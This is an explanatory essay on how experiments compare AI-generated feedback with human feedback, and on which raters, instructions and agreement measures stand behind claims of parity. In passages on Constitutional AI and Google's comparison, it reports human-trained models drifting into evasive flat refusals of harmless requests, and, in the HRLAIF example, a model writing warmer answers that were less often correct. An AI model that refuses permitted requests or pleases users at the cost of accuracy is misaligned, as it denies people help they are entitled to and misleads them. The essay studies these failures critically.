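# Which humans AI-derived norms are compared against when AI feedback is tested against human feedback

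## How AI feedback is compared with human feedback

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, which leaves it prone to repeat the harmful and useless parts of that text, so they train it further on judgements about its answers. At first those judgements came from paid workers. Since 2022 researchers have also used judgements from other language models, mostly because these cost far less.

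Several research groups have tested whether replacing human feedback with AI feedback matters. In these experiments, called feedback-source comparisons, they train one model on people's judgements and another on an AI's, then ask people which model behaves better. They find parity when human raters score the AI-trained model, or the AI's labels themselves, as highly as the human-based alternative. Whether parity is evidence that the AI has arrived at human norms depends a good deal on which humans took part and what they did.

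### From preference labels to a trained model

In an invented example, a user writes that a neighbour plays loud music every night and asks how to get back at him. Response A reads, in full, "I can't help with that." Response B warns that revenge will probably make things worse, and suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and complaining to the council if nothing changes. Someone who reads both and picks B produces a preference label, a record that B was preferred to A for this prompt.

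Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on tens of thousands of such labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and they picked one. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

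The developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

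P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater picks B is about 69%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Adding five to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap between them.

The formula uses the same r for everyone, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If one annotator picks B and another picks A because she thinks the assistant should stay out of neighbours' quarrels, the reward model moves the two scores closer together but cannot record that the annotators hold different views.

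In the last step, the model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the penalty, the model may find strange text that scores well but that nobody would want to read. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains on the labels directly instead of using a separate reward model, but the labels still determine which responses the model learns to favour.

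The reward model replaces the workers in that last step, so no worker needs to read the responses. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this assumes that raters recognise good performance when they see it and that reward models faithfully represent the raters' preferences.

### When an AI supplies the labels

AI feedback training, or RLAIF, keeps this process but replaces the human labeller with an AI judge for some or all of the labels. An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares responses. It receives the prompt, both responses and an instruction, and researchers use the probability it gives each option, say 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, as the label. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results, because the order alone could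 change its choice. Their smallest judge chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs.

The instruction may come from a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI system applies when it criticises, revises or compares responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote two sets of 16 principles about harmlessness, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. In the noisy neighbour example, a first draft might recommend drumming at six in the morning, and the revision would look more like response B. After several rounds of revision, the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI judge compared pairs of responses, each time using a principle drawn at random from the second set. Under one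 of these principles, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

That second stage produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train the reward model, so the "AI-trained" model in this study also learned partly from human feedback.

AI feedback does not require a constitution. Lee and colleagues gave their AI judge either a short instruction that essentially asks which response is better, or a longer one resembling the guidance that human annotators get. They also tried a variant without a reward model, in which the judge scores each response from 1 to 10 while training runs. Someone has to write the instruction in every case, but the shorter it is, the more of the norm has to come from what the judge learned in its own training.

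Constitutions have become longer. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Its model Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the document into a reward with adjustable parts, which required 329 separately scored criteria.

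### The measures

The simplest measure is how often the AI's labels agree with human labels, before any training has happened. The AI judge's more probable choice counts as its label, so a probability of 0.7 for B becomes "B". The agreement rate is the share of the dataset on which that label matches the human one. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs. Because the measure ignores confidence, a probability of 0.51 for B counts the same as near certainty.

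Win rate compares the finished models. Raters choose between a response from the model trained on human labels and one from the model trained on AI labels. The AI-trained model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins over many prompts. At 50%, the raters like the two models equally. Researchers also report win rates against a common baseline, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Similar win rates against the baseline are weaker evidence than a direct comparison, since raters could prefer the two models to the baseline for different reasons.

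Elo scores, familiar from chess, put many models on one scale. If D is a model's score minus its rival's, then

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and equal scores to 50%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. Here too, only differences between scores are meaningful, so an Elo score on its own doesn't measure how harmless a model is.

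For the harmless rate, raters judge each response alone as harmless or harmful. Both answers about the neighbour are harmless, so the pair counts as a tie here, though it counts as a win for the AI-trained model under the other measure. Lee and colleagues used the harmless rate for their safety task because many responses were equally safe, which made ranking them difficult.

### Where people enter

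People do four separate jobs in comparisons of AI and human feedback: writing the principles or the instruction used in their place, labeling the data for the human-trained model, providing the labels that researchers check the AI's labels against, and judging the finished models.

In the Constitutional AI study, the researchers wrote both sets of principles themselves, in what they call an ad hoc way, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. The harm labels for the human-trained model came from earlier work, mainly with freelancers and pieceworkers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons written by Anthropic researchers to check whether language models could recognise the better response. Workers from a different supplier, Surge AI, judged the finished models.

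The overlap falls elsewhere in the Google study, where the human-trained model's labels and the labels for checking the AI judge came from the same existing datasets. The four groups could also be wholly distinct. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen for instance for its representativeness, picks the principles. Add crowdworkers for the training labels, researchers for the check and another firm's raters for the final judging, and nobody appears twice. (The principle writers may not all be human, either. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, list "several Claude models" among the authors.)

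The choice of human comparison group matters because the groups may disagree with one another. Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 examples from the helpful-and-harmless data, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. An AI judge that reproduced the researchers' choices perfectly on those examples would also have agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and a reader who saw only its agreement with the crowdworkers would think it a poor judge.

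The instructions given to raters also matter. Raters asked only which answer to the noisy neighbour's victim is more harmless could reasonably choose A, but they will pick B if told to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that explains itself. Constitutional AI made this change to the instructions between the old harm labels and the new judging.

### What parity could support

The rater pool is the people who gave the labels or ratings. The reference population is the people whose norms a claim of agreement is meant to describe. Parity between AI and human feedback is evidence about the rater pool, but readers tend to take it as a claim about a reference population, which often goes unnamed. People might use parity to support at least three claims.

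The most modest claim is that these raters, on these prompts and under these instructions, like the two models equally. A decent rating study can support this claim if it is large enough. With 100 independent comparisons, a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 40% and 60%, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is weak evidence that raters like the models equally.

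A stronger claim is that the AI's labels reproduce the pool's labels. Testing this requires comparing the labels one by one, on examples that neither the judge nor the reward model has learned from. It also requires a figure for how often members of the pool agree with each other, since 75% agreement between the AI and the pool is impressive if the members agree with each other 75% of the time, but mediocre if they agree 95% of the time. That figure is often missing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no such statistics in most of their methodology sections.

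Showing that people like two models equally does not establish this stronger claim. Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human labels less well than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries), but raters liked the models trained with the two kinds of feedback about equally. Presumably, two reward models can disagree on many pairs of answers and still train a model to give answers that people find equally good.

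The claim that usually draws attention is that the AI's norms match human norms, which requires that the labels express norms. An AI judge and a person might give identical labels for different reasons, with the AI choosing B because it applies a principle against curt refusals and the person choosing B because it is longer and looks like more work. The wording of principles is also a concern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may draw different levels of support, although the paper treats them as logically equivalent. Asking the same people about both versions would be one way to test this.

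The comparison also needs a reference population and a reason to think that the annotator pool represents it. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might have: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or deciding with authority as representatives of the public. A pool that suits one role can be useless for another. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, the designers are the reference population, and it makes sense to drop annotators who disagree with them. If annotators are there to show what a community thinks or to decide on its behalf, dropping those who disagree defeats the purpose.

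A convergence test asks whether norms reached through AI feedback agree with the norms of a stated reference population. An ordinary comparison of feedback sources has most of the parts of such a test, but it doesn't require anyone to state which population the raters represent. That can't be determined from the labels afterwards. Liu and colleagues treat it as a choice of what to estimate (an average preference, a subgroup's, each individual's, or some compromise between them), made before any model is fitted.

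## Who labelled and who judged in the published comparisons

The best-known comparisons of AI and human feedback appeared between 2022 and 2024. Their models are long out of date, but claims that AI feedback works as well as human feedback still often rest on the choices of the people who took part. Some of these people gave labels and others judged finished models, and the instructions for the two jobs differed more often than a reader might expect.

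### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Constitutional AI and the Google study both took their human harm labels from data Anthropic had collected for its earlier helpful and harmless assistant. To collect it, Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and hired freelancers on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

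The researchers had also tried a broader group of Mechanical Turk workers, including people in other countries, but thought these workers' data was considerably lower in quality. They based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. The reason they give for keeping to Americans is therefore data quality, not whose norms the assistant should follow.

The researchers decided which workers to keep by reading their writing. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers looked at how sophisticated and varied these people's conversations with the model were. They guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better at judging which response was more helpful or more harmful. They did not select anyone for agreeing with the researchers or with other workers.

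The researchers avoided filtering workers by agreement because it would have penalised those who often raised difficult topics. These workers tended to get lower agreement scores when other workers reviewed their conversations. A writing test is also biased, because it can screen out people who write plainly or in a second language, even though they may have good judgement about what is harmful.

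The selection produced a group of around 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each platform, who received the high-priority tasks. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so about fifteen people did most of its labelling. A second, larger group of Mechanical Turk workers got tasks less regularly, mainly red-team tasks, in which the worker tries to provoke the model into saying something harmful. This second group therefore probably produced a larger share of the harm labels than of the helpfulness labels.

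Bai and colleagues surveyed both groups. Of the 115 general workers who answered, 82% were white, 9% were Black and 3% were Asian. Only one was Hispanic, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. About 64% had a college or graduate degree, and two people were 65 or older. The 28 select workers who answered were younger, with none over 54. Nineteen were white and 20 had degrees. The published results cover gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but not politics, religion or income, which might matter at least as much to judgements about harm. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can use it to check whether, for example, older workers labelled differently from younger ones.

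Bai and colleagues did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. On the red-team task, workers picked the *more harmful* of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. This was good for exploring how badly the model could behave, but the researchers thought it probably wasn't ideal for teaching good behaviour. A model trained on such labels learns which answers to avoid, and it can avoid nearly all of them by simply refusing.

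The workers did get some guidance. The researchers talked to the select group on Slack every day, including about hard cases, and suggested in one message that confident factual errors be treated as a kind of harm. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task said that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The labels therefore mix the workers' own sense of harm with the researchers', and the proportions can't be determined from the data.

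Workers and researchers agreed 63% of the time, but some of their disagreement may be noise rather than a difference in norms. The largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One explanation is that individual workers sometimes slip or guess, and the model smooths out these errors. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample behind the 63% figure was unusually poor, since the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

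They wrote that a well-calibrated reward model's scores should predict how often users prefer one model to another, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". That condition may hold for users who resemble the survey respondents, but whether it holds for anyone else is an open question.

### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI chose its workers quite differently for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that showed how far human feedback could improve a general assistant. No AI supplied preference labels for InstructGPT, so it is not a comparison of feedback sources, but it shows how much the groups of people behind "human feedback" can differ.

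OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of around 75% agreement with the researchers' own answers on each task. They also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used this last question to get broad coverage because it said it could not legally hire by demographic group.

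Anthropic's selection method let in good writers who disagreed with the researchers, but OpenAI's made it harder for people who disagreed to be selected. OpenAI's contractors are therefore poor independent evidence of what people think.

OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers from the same vendors to check whether InstructGPT pleased people other than those who had trained it. These labellers took no screening test and produced no training data. They too greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on. Screening people for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make them agree more with each other, since the unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points), against 72.6% (plus or minus 1.5) among the screened ones.

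A further test split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the left-out group. This small drop suggests that the models had not just memorised a few people's tastes. But the left-out labellers came through the same two companies and did the same paid job, so the test doesn't show how well the labels would predict the choices of people who don't do that job.

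Only 19 contractors answered OpenAI's voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's larger group all worked in the United States, and nearly three quarters were 35 or over. A researcher who trained one model on each company's labels and found a difference between the models could not tell whether the difference came from age, country, screening, instructions or the prompts.

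The instructions also changed partway through. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but in the final evaluations they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI described as what it really cared about. Most of the prompts came from the company's own customers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labellers, which were shaped by their instructions and by being paid for the work, and it did not claim that these people were the right source of preferences.

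### The people who wrote the attacks

For its comparisons about harm, Constitutional AI used prompts that tempt a model to do harm. Many came from an earlier Anthropic project that Ganguli and colleagues described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In that project, 324 people tried to get models to misbehave. About two thirds of them reported having a degree, and around 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks.

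For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts written by people and another 140,335 that a language model wrote after seeing a few examples. The AI judge compared responses to all of these prompts. The collection is probably less varied than its size suggests, because a model that writes from examples tends to stay close to them.

The attackers' backgrounds affect the comparison even though the attackers judged nothing in it. If none of the 50 most active attackers asked for a caste-based insult or for help pressuring a relative into marriage, the AI judge would rarely have to decide which of two answers to such a request is worse. A comparison could then find parity on every prompt in the collection even if the AI and some group of people disagreed sharply about cases missing from it.

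### How Constitutional AI changed the judges and the question

When people say that AI feedback beat human feedback on harmlessness, they are most often referring to Constitutional AI. Three of the models it compared are relevant here. The first learned only from human labels about helpfulness. The second, the human-trained model, learned from human labels about both helpfulness and harm. The third, the AI-trained model, learned from human labels about helpfulness and AI labels about harm.

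In the final tests, workers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses at every turn. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 such choices for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, across 24 versions of the models saved at different stages of training. Each choice involved two versions, so each version appeared in about 680 harmlessness choices on average. Workers judged the AI-trained models significantly more harmless than the human-trained ones.

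The earlier workers judged only harm, but the Surge AI workers who replaced them also had instructions to prefer the more nuanced, open and thoughtful response when two responses were about equally harmless. The study's main text doesn't give the number or demographics of the Surge AI workers.

The new instruction could account for a good part of the result. As an invented example, suppose that on 30% of prompts the human-trained model flatly refuses while the AI-trained model gives an equally harmless explanation, and that judges split evenly on the other 70%. The same answers would then produce different win rates depending on how judges treat flat refusals. Judges told to prefer explanations would choose the AI-trained model on all of the first 30%, giving it an overall win rate of 65%, or a lead of about 108 Elo points. Judges who saw no difference in harm and picked at random would give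 it a 50% win rate, and judges who thought a flat refusal was always the safest answer would give it only 35%.

Bai and colleagues suspected that the new instruction had lowered the scores of the human-trained model and raised those of the helpfulness-only model, because the two were much closer together than in the company's earlier work. The human-trained model's harmlessness score also fell in the later stages of its training. They attributed this to the model's growing evasiveness, which it had learned from another group's labels and which the new judges marked down.

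I would not call this unfair to human feedback in general, but it was unfair to these particular human labels.

The human-trained model was trained on one criterion and then judged on another. The AI-trained model had an advantage on the second criterion because the same researchers wrote both its constitution and the judges' instructions. One of their stated aims was an assistant that is never evasive, and they had rewritten some principles to steer the AI judge away from overreacting or accusatory answers.

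One of the researchers' motives for using AI feedback was to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed their aims. When they decided that evasiveness was a fault, they could write that into the principles and generate fresh labels, while the human labels still reflected the old aim. The experiment illustrates this advantage in speed and cost well, but it doesn't show that an AI and a group of people given the *same* instruction would have chosen the same responses, or that the AI would have chosen better ones.

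The pool of workers and the instruction changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. The Surge workers might have preferred explanations to refusals without any instruction, or the earlier workers might have followed the new instruction less faithfully. Having the new judges relabel some of the old comparisons, once under each instruction, would have helped separate the two effects.

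Bai and colleagues also measured harmfulness in a way that did not depend on the new instruction. In the earlier red-team project, attackers had rated, from 0 to 4, how well they had succeeded in getting the model to say something harmful. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, both the human-trained and the AI-trained models became steadily less harmful during training, while the helpfulness-only model became more harmful. This supports the view that AI feedback reduces harm as the attackers saw it, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI feedback does so better than human feedback. The researchers also warned that different workers may have used the scale differently.

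### Google's comparison

Lee and colleagues pointed out that Constitutional AI had not directly compared human and AI feedback, so they trained models on human labels and on AI labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The human labels for the two conversation tasks came from the Anthropic workers, and those for summaries came from an earlier OpenAI dataset.

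For summaries and helpfulness, raters ranked several models' responses from best to worst, with no ties allowed. They preferred the AI-trained model to the human-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpfulness, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The AI-trained model beat the baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% of the time for helpfulness, while the human-trained model beat it 73% and 64% of the time.

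On the harmlessness task, raters marked 88% of the AI-trained model's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the baseline. Refusals also counted as harmless, so the AI-trained model's lead did not come from an instruction to prefer explanations, which was a weakness of the comparison in Constitutional AI.

The human and AI labellers also faced much the same question this time. The Anthropic workers had picked the more harmful of two responses, and the harmlessness prompt that Lee and colleagues used asked the AI judge to do the same. The final raters instead decided whether a single response was harmful. A comparative label doesn't record that, because the two responses may both be harmless or both be harmful.

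This may help to explain two findings that seem to conflict. The reward model trained on human labels predicted the Anthropic workers' held-out harmlessness labels slightly better than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% against 69.7%), yet the final raters judged the model trained with AI feedback considerably more harmless. The final raters may have had a different idea of harm from the Anthropic workers, or the two groups may have shared an idea of harm that the AI applied more consistently than tired or hurried people did. Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with both explanations, but only the second would suggest that AI feedback captures human norms.

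Knowing more about the final raters would help decide between these explanations. Lee and colleagues report that three independent raters assessed each item, giving some 18,000 ratings across about 2,000 items and 6,000 responses. They do not say who the raters were, how many took part, which country they lived in or how the company recruited them.

They do report how well the raters agreed, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking. It came to between 0.6 and 0.7, which Lee and colleagues call reasonable. The scale flatters small groups, however. Three people who rank at random will score about 0.33 on average. For three raters, the average correlation between two people's rankings is

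average correlation = (3W − 1) / 2

so a W of 0.6 to 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.55. The raters clearly had something in common, but any two of them would often have ordered the responses differently. When raters who disagree this much must rank responses without ties, some of their choices between two similar models will be close to coin flips, and coin flips pull a win rate towards 50%.

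The raters also preferred longer summaries, or something that goes with length. Summaries from the AI-trained and human-trained models averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. After a statistical correction for length, the two models' win rates over the baseline dropped from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The correction barely changed the AI-trained model's win rate against the human-trained model, which was 47% for summaries and 50% for helpfulness after correction. Length therefore explains much of the apparent improvement over the baseline, but not the parity between the two models. On harmlessness, the correction slightly widened the AI-trained model's lead, to 91% against 78%.

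The way Lee and colleagues chose the final models may also have brought the two models' results closer together. Training produces many versions of a model, and researchers have to pick one for the final test. For both the AI-trained and the human-trained model, they took four high-scoring versions, had a language model judge how often each beat the baseline, and then read a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore helped choose the "human-trained" model that raters saw, and it may have favoured the version most like what AI feedback would have produced. The effect is probably small.

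Although the two models had equal win rates, the researchers noticed different faults in their summaries. The human-trained model sometimes made up plausible details, such as an age that wasn't in the original post, while the AI-trained model sometimes wrote less fluently. Raters then scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the researchers found no significant difference, though with so few examples they could have detected only a large one. If the pattern is real, people who care most about accuracy and people who care most about style would disagree about which model is better, and a pool containing both could still produce a win rate near 50%.

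For fields such as medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues say that the gold standard should be human experts trained to apply strict policies. Such experts are a different reference population from both the Anthropic workers and Lee and colleagues' own raters, so parity with one group would not imply parity with another.

### Preferred but not satisfactory

Another limit of win rates is that they can rise even when people find fewer responses satisfactory. This happened in 2024 work on hybrid reinforcement learning from AI feedback (HRLAIF). Before developing the hybrid method, the researchers trained a model with ordinary AI feedback and had people evaluate it. The evaluators preferred its responses more often than before, which raised its win ratio, but they found a smaller share of them satisfactory.

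These results can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose the person with the noisy neighbour asks which office handles complaints. The old model answers in one curt line, sometimes naming the right office and sometimes a wrong one. The new model always writes warmly and at length, but names the wrong office a little more often. When both answers are wrong, evaluators will tend to pick the warm one, which can happen often enough to raise the win ratio even as the number of usable answers falls.

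The HRLAIF experiment compared a model before and after AI feedback, so it isn't evidence that human labels would have done better. It does show that people can prefer a model whose answers have declined in a way they would notice if asked directly. Of the figures in the Google study, only the harmless rate avoids this problem. The near-even win rates for summaries and helpfulness would look the same whether raters found both models' answers good or both mediocre.

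### What the studies disclose

The table compares the main studies. InstructGPT and the helpful-and-harmless work each describe their workers in some detail, and in both, the people who labelled the data also did much of the judging. The two studies that compare AI feedback with human feedback give some information about the labellers, at least for the harm labels, but almost none about the judges whose choices produced the main result.

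| Study | Human labellers | Judges of the finished models | Instructions | Reported demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-and-harmless data, Bai and colleagues | US Mechanical Turk workers and Upwork freelancers, selected by quality of writing | Crowdworkers from the same project | Pick the more helpful and honest response, or the more harmful one when red-teaming | 115 general and 28 select workers; 82% and 68% white, 64% and 71% with degrees |
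| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, screened partly for agreement with researchers | The same contractors, plus an unscreened second set | Labelling put helpfulness first; judging put truthfulness and harmlessness first | 19 respondents; mostly under 35, from the US or Southeast Asia by OpenAI's description |
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | Harm labels for the human-trained model from the earlier Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Surge AI workers | Labelling asked about harm only; judging favoured explanations over equally harmless evasions | None for the judges in the main text |
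| RLAIF against RLHF, Lee and colleagues | Anthropic's workers for conversations; OpenAI's labellers for summaries | Three unidentified raters per item | Rank responses without ties, or mark each one harmless or harmful | None |

A published constitution, such as the one Anthropic released in January 2026, shows outsiders which norms a developer intended. To find out whose approval the resulting model won, they would also need to know who rated its answers, how the developer chose the raters and what it told them to look for.

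## How an average agreement score hides differences between groups

Even a full description of the raters leaves a problem if researchers then report one score for all of them. An agreement rate is an average over labels, which makes it an average over the groups of people who gave those labels. If w is a group's share of the labels and a is the judge's agreement with that group, then

overall agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

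where the shares add up to 1. The shares count labels, not people. About 20 workers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's early data, so in a pool like that one a group could make up a third of the workers and still have very little weight in the score.

In an invented example, group A gives 80% of the labels and group B gives 20%. An AI judge matches A's labels 78% of the time and B's 58% of the time. A model trained on human labels from a more balanced pool matches each group 74% of the time. Both have an average agreement score of 74%, although the AI judge matches B's labels much less often than the other model does.

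| Invented example | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Score with the 80/20 pool | Score with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 78% | 58% | 74% | 68% |
| Human-trained model | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

A researcher who saw only the pooled scores would report parity. With equal groups, the AI judge would be six points behind.

Readers can't work out each group's agreement from the total. The judge would also score 74% if it matched A on 92.5% of labels and B on none, or A on 67.5% and B on all of them. Agreement with B could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as could agreement with any group that supplies less than about a quarter of the labels.

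Win rates are the same kind of average. If an AI-trained model wins 55% of comparisons judged by A and 30% of those judged by B, its overall win rate in this pool is 50%.

### Majority labels

Many datasets collect several labels for each item and keep only the most common one. If three raters come at random from the 80/20 pool, the chance that at least two of them belong to group B is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

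A group that makes up a fifth of the pool thus holds a majority on about a tenth of the items. Adding raters, the usual way to deal with noisy labels, makes this problem worse. B holds a majority on about 6% of items with five raters and 2% with nine.

Using majority labels also raises the score of a judge that favours the larger group's view. Suppose that on questions about quarrels between neighbours, everyone in A wants the assistant to give advice and everyone in B wants it to stay out. A judge that always gives A's answer will match 80% of the individual labels on these questions, about 90% of the three-person majority labels and about 94% of the five-person ones, even though it never agrees with B. If the dataset stores only the majority label, nobody can discover this later, because B's individual labels are gone.

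*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined eight labelling tasks and found that, in many of them, a significant proportion of annotators had very low agreement with the majority label. Carelessness may explain some of this disagreement, but it is less likely to explain why agreement also varied between sociodemographic groups. The outvoted annotators may be those with the most at stake, since members of a group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often differ from most other raters about it, according to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, warns that accuracy scores based on majority labels can hide much worse performance for the people whose views the vote removed.

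A model can learn from each annotator's labels separately without losing accuracy. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes one that matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. The paper also points out that majority voting can produce inconsistent labels, where one sentence counts as hate speech but another with similar content does not.

Datasets with one label per item don't use a majority vote, but training on them has a similar effect. If 80% of the labels on quarrels between neighbours favour giving advice, the Bradley–Terry formula scores advice about 1.39 points higher than the alternative, and reinforcement learning moves the assistant towards giving advice.

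### Reweighting to a population

If the dataset records which group each label came from, researchers can replace each group's share of the pool in the formula with its share of the reference population. Weighting the groups equally in this way lowered the AI judge's score from 74% to 68%. Reweighting works well when the pool contains a decent number of people from every group and those people label much as the rest of their group would.

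An agreement score can't show how a group differs if none of its members labelled the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study that produced the summary labels in Google's comparison, includes a voluntary survey of 21 labellers, none of whom was 60 or older. Researchers applying the survey's age mix to a population that includes pensioners would have to leave them out or assume that they label like people in their fifties.

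Groups with very few members are nearly as bad. Five nationalities each made up 5% of the survey, which in a sample this small means one person each. If the score were reweighted to match a population that was half American and half British, the one British labeller would count as much as all nine Americans. If that person disliked long summaries, the reweighted score would be calculated as if all British people did.

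Selection can make a group's labellers unrepresentative of the group, even when there are many of them. OpenAI kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, and it dismissed the weakest performers. Suppose, in the invented example, that the researchers belong to group A and keep only those members of B who tend to agree with them. The AI judge might match these people 70% of the time, although it matches B as a whole 58% of the time. With the groups weighted equally, its score is then (78 + 70) / 2 = 74%, and the comparison shows parity again, because weighting corrects B's share of the score but not the selection of its members.

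Researchers also have to choose which groups to compare, and each group's score is itself an average. The 58% for group B could come from the judge matching one half of the group 78% of the time and the other half 38% of the time. The obvious demographic categories may not be the right ones. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that models' judgements of offensiveness were slightly closer to those of Hispanic raters than white raters in one dataset, and that the order reversed in two others.

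### Matching people as well as they match each other

Because people disagree with one another, many researchers consider an AI judge good enough if it matches human labels as often as people match each other. Lee and colleagues applied this standard to summaries. Their AI judge agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. They compared this with an agreement rate of 73–77% in the OpenAI data and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms.

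The two figures aren't quite comparable. The human range probably comes from one subset of the data, where labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus two points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (plus or minus four). OpenAI had kept the labellers behind the 77% figure partly because they agreed with its researchers. In the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

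Lee and colleagues also calculated the AI's 78% agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. Such pairs are probably easier than average, and difficulty mattered a lot in OpenAI's data, where agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. People might well have agreed with each other more than 78% of the time on the confident pairs. The 78% was also the best result from eleven prompts, though this matters less because the plainest prompt reached 76%. Lee and colleagues gave no human agreement rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

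*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own lives, for example by leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's model o3 scored each response by starting at 10 and deducting points for faults listed in a rubric. To check o3's scores, the researchers recruited 468 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and had them rate 900 responses. Each response received an average of 5.2 ratings.

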